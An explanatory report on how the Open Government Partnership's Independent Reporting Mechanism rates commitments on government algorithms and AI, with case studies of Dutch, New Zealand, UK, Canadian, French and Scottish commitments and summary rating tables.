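# How the Open Government Partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism has rated commitments on government algorithms and AI

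## How does the Independent Reporting Mechanism rate a commitment?

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) is a voluntary partnership of governments and civil society groups that began in 2011. More than 70 countries and hundreds of local governments have pursued reforms through it. Member governments develop their reforms with civil society, a process OGP calls co-creation. For most of OGP's history, they published these reforms in action plans lasting two or four years. Each reform in a plan is a commitment. OGP's *Updating OGPʼs Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026) defines a commitment as a promise that typically sets out a problem, the actions that will address it and the milestones along the way.

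Since about 2018, some OGP plans have included commitments on the algorithms and AI systems that public bodies use to assess benefit claims, detect fraud or allocate resources. Governments can easily write such commitments, but outsiders have trouble checking them. The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), OGP's accountability arm, does this checking. It rates the wording of a commitment soon after the government submits its plan, then rates the commitment again after the plan has ended.

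### Who writes the reports

Under the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025), the IRM is part of the Support Unit, OGP's secretariat, but has the final say on its own reports and reports to an International Experts Panel of specialists in transparency, participation and accountability. The Support Unit also publishes guidance and success stories, but its praise for a reform is not an IRM rating.

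A researcher from one of four regional pools does interviews and desk research and writes a draft under the supervision of IRM staff. An outside expert reviews the draft, and Support Unit colleagues may comment. The government's OGP contact and the country's multi-stakeholder forum (the standing group of officials and civil society) then have 21 days to respond. After copy editing and translation, anyone may comment for another 14 days. The IRM decides which changes to make in response to these comments.

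Researchers can have ties to the people they assess, so the Experts Panel runs an ethics taskforce. The taskforce reviewed two cases in the year to March 2026, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26* (2026). It found a perceived conflict of interest in both cases and an actual conflict in one, involving a single commitment, and set conditions to manage them. The IRM released 48 publications that year, including 24 Results Reports, and spent $256,493 in addition to salaries.

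These arrangements let a government argue with a rating but not change it. They do less to protect the IRM as an institution from government influence. The IRM needs approval from both the panel and OGP's Steering Committee to change its products, and the committee includes governments that the IRM rates, including Kenya, Estonia and the United Kingdom. The Open Government Partnership's *OGP Steering Committee Meeting* (2026) records that members at the April session were open to earning revenue from the IRM's research, but cautioned that any such scheme had to be consistent with OGP's independence and credibility.

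### What counts as an algorithm commitment

OGP files these promises under the heading "automated decision-making". In its glossary entry, the Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making*, the heading takes in commitments on the openness of automated decision support within governments. A chapter of OGP's reform guide, the Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence*, lists 27 national and local members with commitments in this area. Five kinds of reform matter most here:

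- An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithmic systems that government bodies use, with a description of each.
- An impact assessment obliges an agency to examine a system's risks; Canada's version requires agencies to publish the assessment before they deploy the system.
- A charter is a set of principles that agencies sign up to, usually without legal force.
- Procurement terms fix what a government must find out about a tool before buying it, such as its potential for bias.
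- An appeal route lets people contest an automated decision or report an error.

The same kind of reform can be legally binding in one country and voluntary in another. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector report*, on a study with the Ada Lovelace Institute and OGP, describes a range from legally binding commitments to voluntary guidelines. This difference strongly affects how the IRM rates a commitment's ambition.

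### Rating the plan as written

The IRM may offer advice in a Co-Creation Brief before a plan exists. It starts rating commitments in the Action Plan Review, which it begins just after a government submits its plan. It assesses every commitment in the review against three indicators.

Verifiability is a yes-or-no judgement on whether a commitment's objectives and actions are clear enough and include activities that someone could objectively check. Under the manual, a "no" ends the assessment, but this has not always happened. The Open Government Partnership's *Results Report* on New Zealand's 2022–2024 plan marks a commitment on access to services as not verifiable, yet still has an entry for it under every other indicator.

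The researcher also rates the open government lens yes or no, based on whether the commitment sets out to make a policy area, an institution or a decision-making process more transparent, participatory or accountable to the public. A plan to publish how a fraud-detection model works would pass, while a plan to buy a better model would fail.

Potential for results is the rating of ambition, and it compares the text of the commitment with the existing state of affairs in that policy area. It has three levels:

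- "Unclear" means that the commitment continues existing practice under existing rules, with no sign of what it adds.
- "Modest" means a positive but standalone step that does not produce binding or institutionalised change across government. The manual's examples are tools such as websites, data releases, training and pilot projects.
- "Substantial" means a possible game changer for the practices, policies or institutions in a field, with binding and institutionalised changes across government.

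Registers and charters will tend to be rated "modest" unless the commitment includes a rule that agencies have to follow, because a register is on its face a website with data and a charter usually binds nobody. For a register, a "modest" rating is therefore fairly good evidence that nothing in the text would compel departments to fill it, but weak evidence about how well officials designed it. The review concentrates on what the IRM calls promising commitments, and a commitment rated "modest" qualifies if it is verifiable and has an open government lens.

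The IRM may also cluster commitments that share a policy objective. For example, it could cluster a commitment to build an algorithm register with another in the same plan to introduce impact assessments. The pair would then get one rating for potential for results and, later, one for early results, while each commitment would keep its own rating for completion. A weak commitment can therefore get a higher results rating than it would alone, and a strong one can get a lower rating. A tally of results across countries should count each cluster once.

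For four-year plans, which governments must refresh at the two-year mark, the IRM publishes an extra report called the Midterm Review. It covers the refresh, and in it the IRM applies the same three indicators to new and significantly amended commitments. The IRM considers an amendment significant if it would change at least one of the earlier codings. The review includes only a general update on implementation, so a commitment in a four-year plan can end before the IRM rates its results.

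### Rating what happened

Research for the Results Report begins when the implementation period ends. The report has two indicators, completion and early results, which measure different things.

Completion measures how far the government carried out the activities it promised. The manual names five levels and sets no numerical thresholds between them, so the New Zealand report is the better guide to their use:

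- "No evidence available" is for cases where the search for evidence fails. The researcher must first look in the country's OGP repository and try the responsible official at least twice, by at least two means of communication.
- "Not started" went to the service-access commitment, which the responsible department never advanced.
- "Limited" went to a reform of company-ownership disclosure that got as far as cabinet decisions, with no bill before parliament.
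- "Substantial" went to research on citizens' assemblies that produced its reports but left one milestone without explicit completion.
- "Complete" went to a commitment that met all its milestones.

The early results rating measures what changed because of the work. The change can be in practices, policies or institutions, or in the conditions for trust between citizens and the state. In the Open Government Partnership's *Researcher Guidance* (2023), the IRM tells its researchers to weigh the depth of the change against the evidence that it will last. The two combine roughly as follows.

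| Depth of change | No evidence that it will last | Evidence that it will last |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | No notable results | Moderate results, if it could clearly lead to significant change |
| Game-changing | Moderate results | Significant results |

"No notable results" means little or no positive change, and it also covers the very rare cases where a commitment made things worse. "Moderate results" means a meaningful improvement that falls short of "significant results" in depth, durability or both. "Significant results" requires a change that transformed business as usual and evidence that it will continue, such as a legal mandate or a settled pattern of behaviour. A commitment that had no connection to open government as carried out gets "no notable results", whatever else it achieved.

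The guidance has no example about algorithms, but its other examples are easy to apply to them. A participation platform is a moderate result if some institutions use it occasionally, and a significant one if institutions use it systematically and learn from it. A binding whistleblower law can count as significant before its mechanisms operate. Similarly, a law requiring every ministry to register its algorithms might be rated significant, the top level, while the register is still empty. The indicator measures institutional change, so a high score need not mean that anyone affected by an algorithm has noticed a difference yet.

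### Why old and new ratings do not line up

Both the ambition scale and the results scale have changed since governments began making algorithm commitments. For plans before 2020, the IRM rated ambition as "potential impact", with "transformative" as the top level. A report template from the Open Government Partnership (2019) lists a transformative rating among the conditions for a "starred" commitment, the IRM's mark of distinction at the time. Starting with the 2020 plans, the IRM replaced "potential impact" with "potential for results".

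The IRM rated results with an indicator called "Did It Open Government?" until August 2023, when it introduced an "early results" indicator for all commitments whose implementation started in 2021 or later. A 2020 plan can therefore have both the new ambition rating and the old results rating.

A rise from "marginal" in one plan to "moderate" in the next does not prove progress, because the two ratings come from different scales. The old results scale, "Did It Open Government?", had five levels: one for a worsening, one for no change, and then "marginal", "major" and "outstanding". The early results scale has only two positive levels, so "moderate", the lower of them, covers a much wider range of results than "marginal" did. A deep change that would once have been "major" is now "moderate" if nothing suggests that it will last, and a slight change that might have been "marginal" can now be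 rated "no notable results". The scales also measure different things. The old one measured whether the milestones had made government more open, while early results measures whether the commitment achieved its goal and can count unplanned effects.

The Open Government Partnership's policy-area page on automated decision-making adds to the confusion because it still defines early results as a comparison of transparency, participation and accountability before and after the plan, which is close to the old question.

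### A worked example

Suppose a digital ministry commits to creating a template for entries in an algorithm register and holding a workshop to teach departments how to use it. The ministry delivers both on time, but when the plan ends, no department has published an entry.

In the Action Plan Review, this commitment counts as verifiable because anyone can check whether the template exists and whether the workshop took place. It has an open government lens because its aim is disclosure. Its potential for results is "modest" because neither the template nor the workshop creates any obligations.

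In the Results Report, the researcher rates completion by whether the ministry carried out the promised activities. It carried out both, so the rating is "complete". For early results, the researcher looks at what has changed. The public knows no more about any government algorithm than it did before, and no rule requires departments to publish later. The change is shallow and nothing suggests that it will grow, so the rating is "no notable results". If one or two departments had published trial entries, the rating could have been "moderate", the level the guidance gives to successful pilots. If the ministry had promised published entries, the same events would probably have been rated "limited" for completion.

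Two commitments in New Zealand's plan, neither about algorithms, had completion ratings that didn't match their results. A commitment to tighten scrutiny of exemptions from the freedom of information law was complete but had no notable results, while one on community engagement had limited completion but moderate results.

### Limits of the method, and the 2026 review

The IRM assesses results soon after a plan ends. In the redesign of its reports described in the Open Government Partnership's *IRM Refresh* (2020), it planned to deliver the Results Report four months after a plan's end. For New Zealand's plan, which ran to the end of 2024, it interviewed the responsible officials in January 2025. Within a few months, the IRM can establish that a register exists, but it can rarely learn whether journalists use it or whether anyone has used it to overturn a decision.

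The rating also doesn't reflect reversals that happen after the period a report covers. In *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, a post to an online group, Daniel objected that the next administration had rolled back accomplishments from that period. The administration had abolished or effectively disbanded both the Open Government Secretariat and its federal advisory committee.

The evidence is also thin in places, and much of it comes from the governments being assessed. For New Zealand, the IRM approached 12 civil society individuals and organisations, and five responded. The commission responsible for the commitment on the community engagement tool supplied the count of agencies using it. Interviews and documents can show what an agency published and what its critics think of it, but the manual has no separate step for testing an algorithm or checking whether a register is complete.

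The rating method is now under review. On 4 February 2026, the Steering Committee replaced the action plan with the individual commitment as OGP's basic unit. According to the Open Government Partnership's *FAQs on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026), governments may submit commitments at any time, singly or in batches, to run for between one and six years. This disrupts the existing system, in which the IRM rates all the commitments in a plan when the plan ends. The IRM commissioned an options paper in December 2025 on the scope and timing of its products, and the Open Government Partnership's *Updated OGP Action Framework (2026)* (2026) still described the new method as under development in autumn 2026.

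The IRM has paused Action Plan Reviews for any plan that arrived after 4 February, so for now an algorithm commitment in such a plan goes ahead without a rating for ambition. The Open Government Partnership was still publishing some Action Plan Reviews in November 2026, and Results Reports and Midterm Reviews continue.

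## What ratings did the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom receive?

All three countries have made commitments on government algorithms in their OGP plans, and none has received the top rating for results. The results column uses two rating scales, and "marginal" comes from the older one.

| Plan | Commitment | Ambition | Completion | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2018–2020 | 6, open algorithms | Moderate | Limited | Not assessed |
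| Netherlands 2020–2022 | 12, open algorithms | Modest (for a cluster) | Substantial | Marginal (for a cluster) |
| Netherlands 2023–2027 | 7, explainable algorithms | Unclear | Not yet rated | Not yet rated |
| Netherlands 2023–2027 | 8, algorithm guide | Unclear | Not yet rated | Not yet rated |
| Netherlands 2023–2027 | 9, citizens' control and rights | Modest | Not yet rated | Not yet rated |
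| New Zealand 2018–2021 | 8, algorithm review and charter | Noteworthy | At least substantial | Marginal |
| New Zealand 2022–2024 | 8, transparency of algorithm use | Modest | Substantial | Moderate |
| United Kingdom 2021–2023 | 3, challenging algorithm-assisted decisions | Unclear | Complete | No notable results |

### The first two Dutch commitments

In October 2017, after members of parliament had raised concerns about bias, the Dutch government agreed to find out how widely it used algorithms. In Commitment 6 of its 2018–2020 plan, it promised to write guidelines for making algorithms public, turn them into a decision tree, and test both by opening one to three algorithms. It also promised a report on the legal and technical questions and a series of workshops.

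Scheffers assessed this commitment for the IRM in *Netherlands Design Report 2018–2020* and rated its potential impact "moderate", one level below the top of the old scale. The plan did not explain how officials would choose the pilot algorithm or how the work related to studies the government had already accepted. Scheffers thought the commitment was unlikely to change much about how central government used algorithms, but saw it as a possible first step towards transparency. The IRM called it one of four noteworthy commitments in the plan. Scheffers also advised officials to identify the algorithms that most influenced government decisions and audit them for bias.

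The IRM rated completion of the commitment "limited", which was too low for it to assess results. Scheffers, in *Netherlands Transitional Results Report 2018–2020*, found that a task force had met twice, but found no evidence of a draft report, a decision tree or an opened algorithm. The main problem, as with one other stalled commitment in the plan, was that staff had gone on long leave or rotated into other posts and were not immediately replaced. Nobody seems to have tried to open an algorithm, so the failure is poor evidence of how hard that is.

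By the time of the 2020–2022 plan, a Dutch court had banned SyRI, an algorithm that the government used to fight fraud, because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The national Court of Audit had also reported that officials paid little attention to ethics or possible bias in their algorithms. In Commitment 12 of the plan, the interior ministry and its partners promised to create a human rights impact assessment for algorithms and use it to set standards for outside suppliers. They also promised to improve the terms on which government bought algorithms and to work towards common definitions.

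In the Open Government Partnership's *Action Plan Review* for that plan, the IRM decided that Commitment 12 had no open government lens. It gave no reason alongside the rating, but its analysis suggests it decided this because the government had not promised to open any more algorithms, or said whether agencies would have to use the assessments or publish the findings. Officials could have carried out the plan in full without telling the public anything new about any particular system.

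Under the IRM's procedure, researchers should cluster only commitments that are verifiable and have an open government lens, so this "no" should have kept the commitment out of any cluster. The IRM still grouped it with two others, on open data communities and open-source software. It rated the potential of the three together as "modest" and listed the cluster among the plan's promising commitments. It also recommended that the government publish the impact assessments and make them mandatory, and cited Amsterdam's algorithm register as an example of public outreach.

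The second attempt went much better. In its Results Report on the plan, the Open Government Partnership rated Commitment 12 "substantial" for completion. The government had published the impact assessment, which helps policymakers discuss whether to develop an algorithmic application. The IRM could not verify the work on procurement terms or the practical guidance for buyers, so the government may not have carried out the part of the commitment that dealt most directly with suppliers.

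The government had also launched a national algorithm register, which listed 109 algorithms in April 2023. The IRM found a marginal gain in openness because, it said, the register had brought government algorithms into one place. Its earlier review had not included a register among the commitment's aims.

The figure of 109 is hard to interpret because the IRM had noted in its earlier review that the extent of algorithm use in government still seemed to be largely unknown. The register might have covered most of the important systems or a small fraction of them. The formal results rating applies to the whole cluster, but the IRM used the word "marginal" when it described the register itself.

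### The 2026 Dutch ratings

Algorithms became a theme of the four-year plan that followed only when the government refreshed it in December 2025. The interior ministry had asked a civil society coalition called Talking About Information to lead the refresh, and the coalition published an open call for proposals. Three of the seven new commitments concern algorithms. A company or foundation leads each of the three, and the leads have signed an agreement that sets up a joint steering committee. The three commitments have a combined budget of EUR 78,710, or about EUR 26,000 each if it is split equally.

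The IRM rated the ambition of all three in Open Government Partnership's *Midterm Review* (2026), which came out in July.

Under the Netherlands' Commitment 7, the consultancy M&I/Partners will map what citizens need to know about the government's use of algorithms, then write guidelines on how to tell them. The IRM rated the commitment's potential "unclear" because the country already has guidebooks, model frameworks and model provisions on the subject. This is arguably harsh, since a team at the interior ministry plans to use the work in a revision of the General Administrative Law Act, on duties of algorithmic transparency, and a law would bind agencies, which another guidebook would not. But the revision is a separate process, and M&I/Partners can only supply material for it.

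Commitment 8 continues a project that the company InnoValor began in 2021. Its Algorithm Guide uses pictograms to show important features of an algorithm, such as whether it uses personal information, much as a viewing guide does for films. The IRM also rated this commitment "unclear". The pictograms are still in testing, and the government will decide whether to formally adopt them only after the commitment ends. InnoValor also plans to use a 2021 survey that may be out of date, although it would check new versions with citizens.

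Commitment 9 is the only one of the three that the IRM rated "modest". Waag Futurelab, a foundation, will build a prototype website where people can learn about information requests on government algorithms, submit requests and complaints, and read the government's replies. At present, departments have to publish information only after they have processed a request, and they cannot see what people have asked other departments. A single site would therefore add something new, but the foundation has promised only a prototype. Someone would still have to build a working version and persuade the government to use it.

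This doubt about government uptake applies to most of the plan's new commitments. The IRM found that they lacked details on how their results would enter policy or practice, and that less than two years remained to carry them out. An interior ministry official defended the open-ended design of the algorithm commitments as a way to test ideas before deciding how to scale them up. The IRM also thought that government departments' role in choosing the topics gave some protection against the results going unused.

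The IRM gave a higher rating to a neighbouring commitment on open-source software. It raised that commitment's potential to "substantial" after the government added a milestone to create an office serving all ministries, even though the office's role was still vague. The algorithm commitments probably rated lower largely because none of them creates a permanent body or a rule.

### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

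New Zealand's Commitment 8 of 2018–2021 began with a review of how agencies used algorithms and led to the Algorithm Charter, a set of voluntary standards for safe and ethical use in the public sector. The IRM had called the commitment noteworthy at the design stage. Booth's *New Zealand Transitional Results Report 2018–2021* recorded progress on the charter but rated the early results "marginal". Four other commitments in the plan got the same rating, and only one, on engagement with parliament, received a higher one. Booth described much of the plan's completed work as groundwork for more ambition in the next plan.

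In September 2022, twelve civil society organisations submitted 11 draft commitments to the Public Service Commission, which runs New Zealand's OGP process. According to the IRM's *Action Plan Review* for 2022–2024, the commission included two of them in the plan and covered the subjects of two more, including algorithms, in less ambitious commitments of its own. Because the government decided late who would lead the algorithm commitment (Commitment 8), its intended outputs were unclear. The IRM recommended concrete targets for algorithmic transparency.

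Officials were cautious because they wanted to avoid duplicating existing programmes or needing significant new resources. Four organisations, including Amnesty International's New Zealand branch, withdrew from the country's open government work because they were dissatisfied with how little influence they had on the final plan.

The Open Government Partnership's Results Report rates Commitment 8 as verifiable and as having an open government lens, with "modest" potential, "substantial" completion and "moderate" early results. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, set up a community of practice where the charter's signatories could compare experiences. The group met five times between June 2023 and July 2024. In December 2023, Stats NZ published a toolkit to help agencies weigh the benefits and risks of an algorithm, along with a phased plan for acting on a review of the charter's first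 year.

The consultancy Salinger Privacy compared the toolkit with fourteen other risk assessment frameworks from New Zealand and Australia and highlighted its strengths. The OECD added the toolkit to a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

The coalition government that took office after the 2023 general election had different priorities and cut public spending. Officials working on the plan slowed down or stopped while they waited to learn what the new ministers wanted. They fully or substantially completed only three of the plan's eight commitments, compared with nine of twelve in the previous plan. Commitment 8 was one of the three, but a shortage of resources limited Stats NZ's consultation with outsiders and its work on some of the review's recommendations.

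The "moderate" rating for results looks generous. The IRM's main evidence of change inside an agency is a police policy on adopting new technologies, published in July 2024. Stats NZ knew of no agency that had published a completed algorithm impact assessment by June 2025, although the recommendation was to publish them for higher-risk algorithms. The IRM found no notable results from the same plan's commitment on freedom of information exemptions, which produced guidance for officials. The toolkit is more substantial than that guidance, which may justify the higher rating, but the IRM did not show that either commitment let the public see more than before.

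### The objections from civil society

Andrew Ecclestone of the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties made a similar objection in comments that the Open Government Partnership published alongside the report. He argued that a commitment with "transparency and accountability" in its title should help the public see how government uses algorithms, but that its milestones concerned only government agencies. The council had offered to help plan and carry out the work, but Stats NZ did not take up the offer.

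The council had also repeatedly asked for the community of practice to admit people from outside government. According to the council, Stats NZ replied that the group was not mature enough and that officials would not speak candidly in front of outsiders. That worry is reasonable for some meetings, but it does not explain why the group publishes no agendas, papers or minutes, which the council also complained about.

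In response to an earlier round of comments, the IRM added the statement about unpublished impact assessments. The council then asked for a sentence describing the community of practice as a closed group of officials, but the published report doesn't include one. The ratings of "substantial" and "moderate" reflect little of this dispute.

The council also pointed to government papers on a proposal to leave OGP. It said Public Service Commission officials lobbied for the proposal from December 2023 to December 2024, without telling their civil society partners, until ministers declined to let it go to cabinet. The council saw this as one reason the commission had not pressed departments to finish their commitments. The IRM's report confirms that the commission considered leaving but does not make that link.

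The council's complaint also reveals an inconsistency in how the IRM rated different countries. New Zealand and the Netherlands both promised tools to help officials assess algorithms, and neither required agencies to publish the assessments. The IRM found that New Zealand's commitment had an open government lens but the Dutch one did not, probably because New Zealand had stated transparency as an aim. Of the two governments, only the Dutch one ended up with a public register.

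### The United Kingdom

Commitment 3 of the UK's 2021–2023 plan dealt with how someone can challenge a decision that officials made with the help of an algorithm, a question the Dutch and New Zealand tools mostly left unanswered. The IRM rated the commitment "complete" and its potential "unclear", and found no notable results.

These ratings are consistent because the milestones required research into the question but no action on the findings. Someone who wanted to contest a decision would have had the same options as before.

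The UK's "unclear" rating is easier to dispute, because research on a neglected problem can be useful in itself, but it is consistent with the IRM's ratings of two Dutch research commitments reviewed in 2026. The IRM rated a study of how people reuse government data "unclear", because it was uncertain whether and how the government would follow up. It rated a study of exemptions from disclosure "modest", because the findings would feed into an advisory council's guidelines. In the UK commitment, no milestone committed anyone to using the research.

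OGP has also published a success story that credits the UK plan with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to publish information about their algorithmic tools. But the government launched the standard in November 2021, before the plan appeared in January 2022.

Commitment 3 cannot have produced a standard that already existed. Talks about a plan start well before its publication, so campaigners may have used them to press for the standard, but crediting the talks would require evidence of what the campaigners asked for and how officials responded. The plan may also have helped keep attention on the standard, which the government later made mandatory for central departments, but the IRM's finding of no notable results is the better guide to what the commitment achieved.

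## What does the record show in other countries and in local governments?

In its 2018–2021 plan, Canada promised a directive to govern how federal departments automate decisions. None of the Dutch, New Zealand or UK commitments included such a rule. The IRM still rated the Canadian commitment's ambition two levels below the top of its old scale, and it never rated the results.

### Canada's impact assessments

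The directive was a small part of Commitment 4, on digital government and services. Most of the commitment's seven milestones covered other matters, such as a dashboard on the performance of public services and the release of open-source code. Under Milestone 4.7, the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments are run, would write the directive. It would also create an algorithmic impact assessment to help departments understand and reduce the risks of automated decision systems. The milestone also covered procurement arrangements for AI, a curriculum for public servants and an international conference.

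The IRM rated the potential impact of the whole commitment "minor" in its design review, which appears in the Open Government Partnership's *Digital Government and Services*. It found that the government had listed activities without identifying the problem they would solve. It also doubted that Milestone 4.7 served any of OGP's values, because the milestone mainly spread information about AI within the public service. Civil society groups accepted the political case for putting service reform in the plan, but thought the government was confusing digital government with open government.

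The doubt about Milestone 4.7 was reasonable given its wording. The government promised that an assessment tool would be available, but didn't promise that anyone outside government would see a completed assessment. The directive Canada later adopted was stronger. *Digital Governance*, the Open Government Partnership's guide for reformers, presents it as an example to follow because it makes agencies publish their assessments. This praise doesn't contradict the IRM's low rating, which applied to the promise rather than the directive.

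Paré (2024) rated completion "substantial" in *Canada Transitional Results Report 2018–2021*. The government's tracker showed four of the seven milestones complete and substantial progress on the other three. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and the secretariat published the assessment tool in an open-source repository.

Paré gave results ratings only to commitments that had a strong design or produced "major" or "outstanding" changes. Commitment 4, whose design was rated weak, did not receive one. This suggests that the IRM saw no major change from the commitment, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes. Paré concluded that the plan as a whole had improved services without significantly changing government practice.

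The plan may also have done little to bring about the directive. The government launched the plan in December 2018 with a January 2019 deadline for the directive, so officials must have done much of the drafting before the launch. Paré found that many of the plan's commitments were initiatives already under way.

Some evidence from outside the IRM suggests that departments have used the tool. The Government of Canada's open data portal includes an assessment of automation tools for processing privately sponsored refugee applications, which the immigration department released in December 2022, and one for a staffing pilot project, released in February 2024. Two examples can't show how many departments comply, but they are more than the record shows for New Zealand, where Stats NZ knew of no published assessments.

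Another commitment in the Canadian plan would have shown the public more directly how government models work. Statistics Canada and its partners were to provide microsimulation models, which estimate how a policy would affect people, to help explain to citizens how government designs programmes. Paré found limited progress on this milestone. By December 2020, only part of the technical infrastructure was in place, and the pandemic had delayed the rest.

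### France's two attempts

Under France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, officials must tell people when they use an algorithm to make an individual decision about them, and must explain its main rules on request. People can also request the source code. But agencies were not yet complying at the end of 2017, and people complained about the systems that handle university admissions. A student union won a court case against the Université des Antilles, which had refused to disclose the algorithm it used to select applicants.

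Commitment 6 of France's 2018–2020 plan was meant to help agencies catch up with the law. Etalab, the government's open data team, would organise hackathons and write five case studies of public algorithms, recommendations on what agencies should disclose, and a guide to opening source code. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Transparency of Public Algorithms*, the IRM rated the commitment's potential impact as "minor". The IRM thought that the case studies and guidance could help with technical and legal obstacles, but objected that the commitment did not require agencies to publish information about algorithms that affect people's lives.

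The text of the commitment ends with separate promises from individual bodies. The education ministry undertook to open "various of its algorithms and source codes", and the national cybersecurity agency promised to open the code of a secure operating system. The IRM, however, assessed the four numbered milestones and said that the commitment included no new publication of algorithms or source code. Counting the ministry's promise might not have changed the rating, because "various" is too vague to check.

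The IRM rated completion "limited" and did not rate results. Etalab published two guides and ran a webinar for officials, but the government gave the case studies a lower priority, and the IRM found no evidence of hackathons.

The IRM had recommended that the next plan go beyond supporting agencies and commit to opening algorithms. In Commitment 44 of the 2021–2023 plan, the government instead promised to help ministries build algorithm registers. Its only two milestones were to start implementing the registers by March 2022 and to carry out an interim evaluation by the end of that year.

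The Open Government Partnership's *Build public algorithm registers* records that the IRM found the French commitment verifiable but without an open government lens, and rated its potential "unclear". It gives no reason alongside the ratings. For transparency, the IRM asks whether the government will disclose more or better information, as the Open Government Partnership explains in its review of France's next plan. The French government argued that the registers would give civil society an overview of the algorithms in use, but admitted that publishing them was difficult at present. Neither milestone required publication, so a ministry could have met both with an internal inventory. This is probably why the IRM found no open government lens, even though a public register would seem to be a transparency measure.

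The IRM probably rated the register commitment "unclear" because the government described the register as something the law already required. That seems harsh for a country where agencies had been ignoring the law, because a serious push for compliance could have changed a lot. The IRM gave this rating to 27 of the last 30 commitments in the plan, including many that went on to have moderate results, so it wasn't singling out algorithms.

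In its Results Report on the plan, the Open Government Partnership rated completion of Commitment 44 "limited" and found no notable results. Ministries had begun the process by publishing roadmaps, but the government reported delays to the milestones, and the IRM received no evidence of an evaluation. Of the plan's 59 commitments, 48 were complete or substantially complete and 31 had early results.

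A neighbouring commitment suggests that finishing the work might not have led to a better results rating. The government completed a website listing the source code agencies use. The IRM accepted that this had an open government lens but found no notable results. The site digitised information previously available in a PDF.

### Uruguay and Italy

According to the Open Government Partnership, Uruguay committed to creating a body with members from several sectors to oversee the government's use of AI. OGP's guide describes the commitment in one line and gives no IRM rating for it.

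A commitment to an oversight body could rate higher than one to a register or a set of guidelines, as the Dutch commitment on open-source software did once it included a permanent office. The rating would depend largely on the powers in Uruguay's text, because a body that can demand documents from a ministry is a stronger check than one that only gives advice.

Under its national recovery plan, Italy aims to identify and reduce the risk of bias in the AI systems that public administrations use. It plans to hold national dialogues in which civil society would help monitor discrimination and shape how the public sector uses AI. The Open Government Partnership lists this commitment among the most inspiring in its Open Gov Challenge, a campaign for more ambitious reforms. The praise comes from the Support Unit and is for what Italy has promised. The listing includes no ratings and doesn't mention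 any duty on agencies to act on what the dialogues find. Such a duty would matter a great deal for an ambition rating.

### Scotland and Austin

OGP's guide lists Amsterdam, New York and Nantes as cities that publicised their use of automated decisions much sooner than their national governments did, for example through algorithm registers. Ratings of local plans may not come from the IRM. OGP has a standard end-of-commitment form for local members, on which a named evaluator rates completion and results, and the form still uses the older results scale.

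Scotland has its own OGP membership alongside the UK's. McDevitt (2026), in *Scotland Open Government Action Plan 2021-2025*, assessed the plan as an independent reporter, under the title "Independent Monitoring Body". He drew on the IRM's method so that readers could compare Scotland with other members. The ratings are his own, based on documents and on interviews with twelve government representatives and four from civil society.

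The Scottish government promised a public register of AI algorithms as the last of six actions in a commitment on open data. By 2024 it had added more detailed aims, which were to roll the register out across the public sector in phases, record all corporate uses of AI and build guidance into purchasing.

McDevitt rated this action substantially complete. The government had launched the Scottish AI Register, but at the end of the plan it was still identifying uses of AI across the public sector. Officials were focusing on a governance policy and a risk management tool, which they expected to help extend the register after the plan ended. He describes the register without giving the number of entries, so it is hard to tell how much the public could learn from it.

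McDevitt's *End of Commitment Report* rated completion of the commitment as a whole "substantial" and its result for disclosure of information "major". It marked participation and accountability "not applicable". Readers can learn very little about the register from the "major" rating, because McDevitt's discussion of that result gives the register only one sentence. He gave the rating because the government had moved beyond publishing more data and was building the culture and infrastructure for sharing it. The main evidence in his final report is a programme that trained 52 organisations to manage data better. A new search engine for public datasets also grew from about 7,500 entries in December 2023 to more than 25,000 by the end of the plan.

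The rating seems generous even for the commitment as a whole. The question on the form is whether the government disclosed more information or made it easier to reach. The search engine fits that question well, but the training mostly improved how organisations manage data internally, and McDevitt found that the commitment remained largely inward-facing. He also rated the plan's fiscal transparency commitment "major", although he described many of its achievements as incremental and the government never delivered its main product, a public spending portal. An IRM researcher might have rated both commitments lower.

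The final report was also meant to draw lessons for Scotland's next plan, which has ethical use of technology as one of its four themes. McDevitt found that the 2021–2025 plan had achieved less than earlier ones but had taught officials more, and that shortages of money and staff had limited its ambition. Civil society members wanted someone more senior to lead the data work, so that it would not depend on a small, dedicated team. The data team pointed out that it controls central government's data but can only support other public bodies. A register meant for the whole public sector could well face the same problem.

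Austin, Texas, made a commitment that would help individual residents more than most national commitments would. According to the Open Government Partnership (OGP), the city will work with residents on a framework for assessing AI tools before it buys or uses them. The assessment would cover how a tool works, its potential for bias and what could reduce that bias. Officials and residents could also report errors, bias and abuse once a tool is in use. OGP lists this commitment alongside Italy's and again does not assess whether the city has carried it out.

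### The ratings together

In the table, "old" means the ambition rating is "potential impact" and the results rating is "Did It Open Government?". "New" means they are "potential for results" and "early results", respectively. Completion uses the same levels throughout.

| Country | Plan | Subject | Ambition | Completion | Results | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2018–2021 | Digital government, including impact assessments | Minor | Substantial | Not assessed | Old |
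| France | 2018–2020 | Transparency of public algorithms | Minor | Limited | Not assessed | Old |
| France | 2021–2023 | Algorithm registers | Unclear | Limited | No notable results | New |
| Netherlands | 2018–2020 | Open algorithms | Moderate | Limited | Not assessed | Old |
| Netherlands | 2020–2022 | Open algorithms | Modest (cluster) | Substantial | Marginal (cluster) | New for ambition, old for results |
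| Netherlands | 2023–2027 | Explainable algorithms | Unclear | Not yet rated | Not yet rated | New |
| Netherlands | 2023–2027 | Algorithm guide | Unclear | Not yet rated | Not yet rated | New |
| Netherlands | 2023–2027 | Citizens' control and rights | Modest | Not yet rated | Not yet rated | New |
| New Zealand | 2018–2021 | Algorithm review and charter | Noteworthy | At least substantial | Marginal | Old |
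| New Zealand | 2022–2024 | Transparency of algorithm use | Modest | Substantial | Moderate | New |
| United Kingdom | 2021–2023 | Challenging algorithm-assisted decisions | Unclear | Complete | No notable results | New |
| Scotland (local) | 2021–2025 | Open data, including an AI register | Not part of the final assessment | Substantial | Major | Old, applied by McDevitt |

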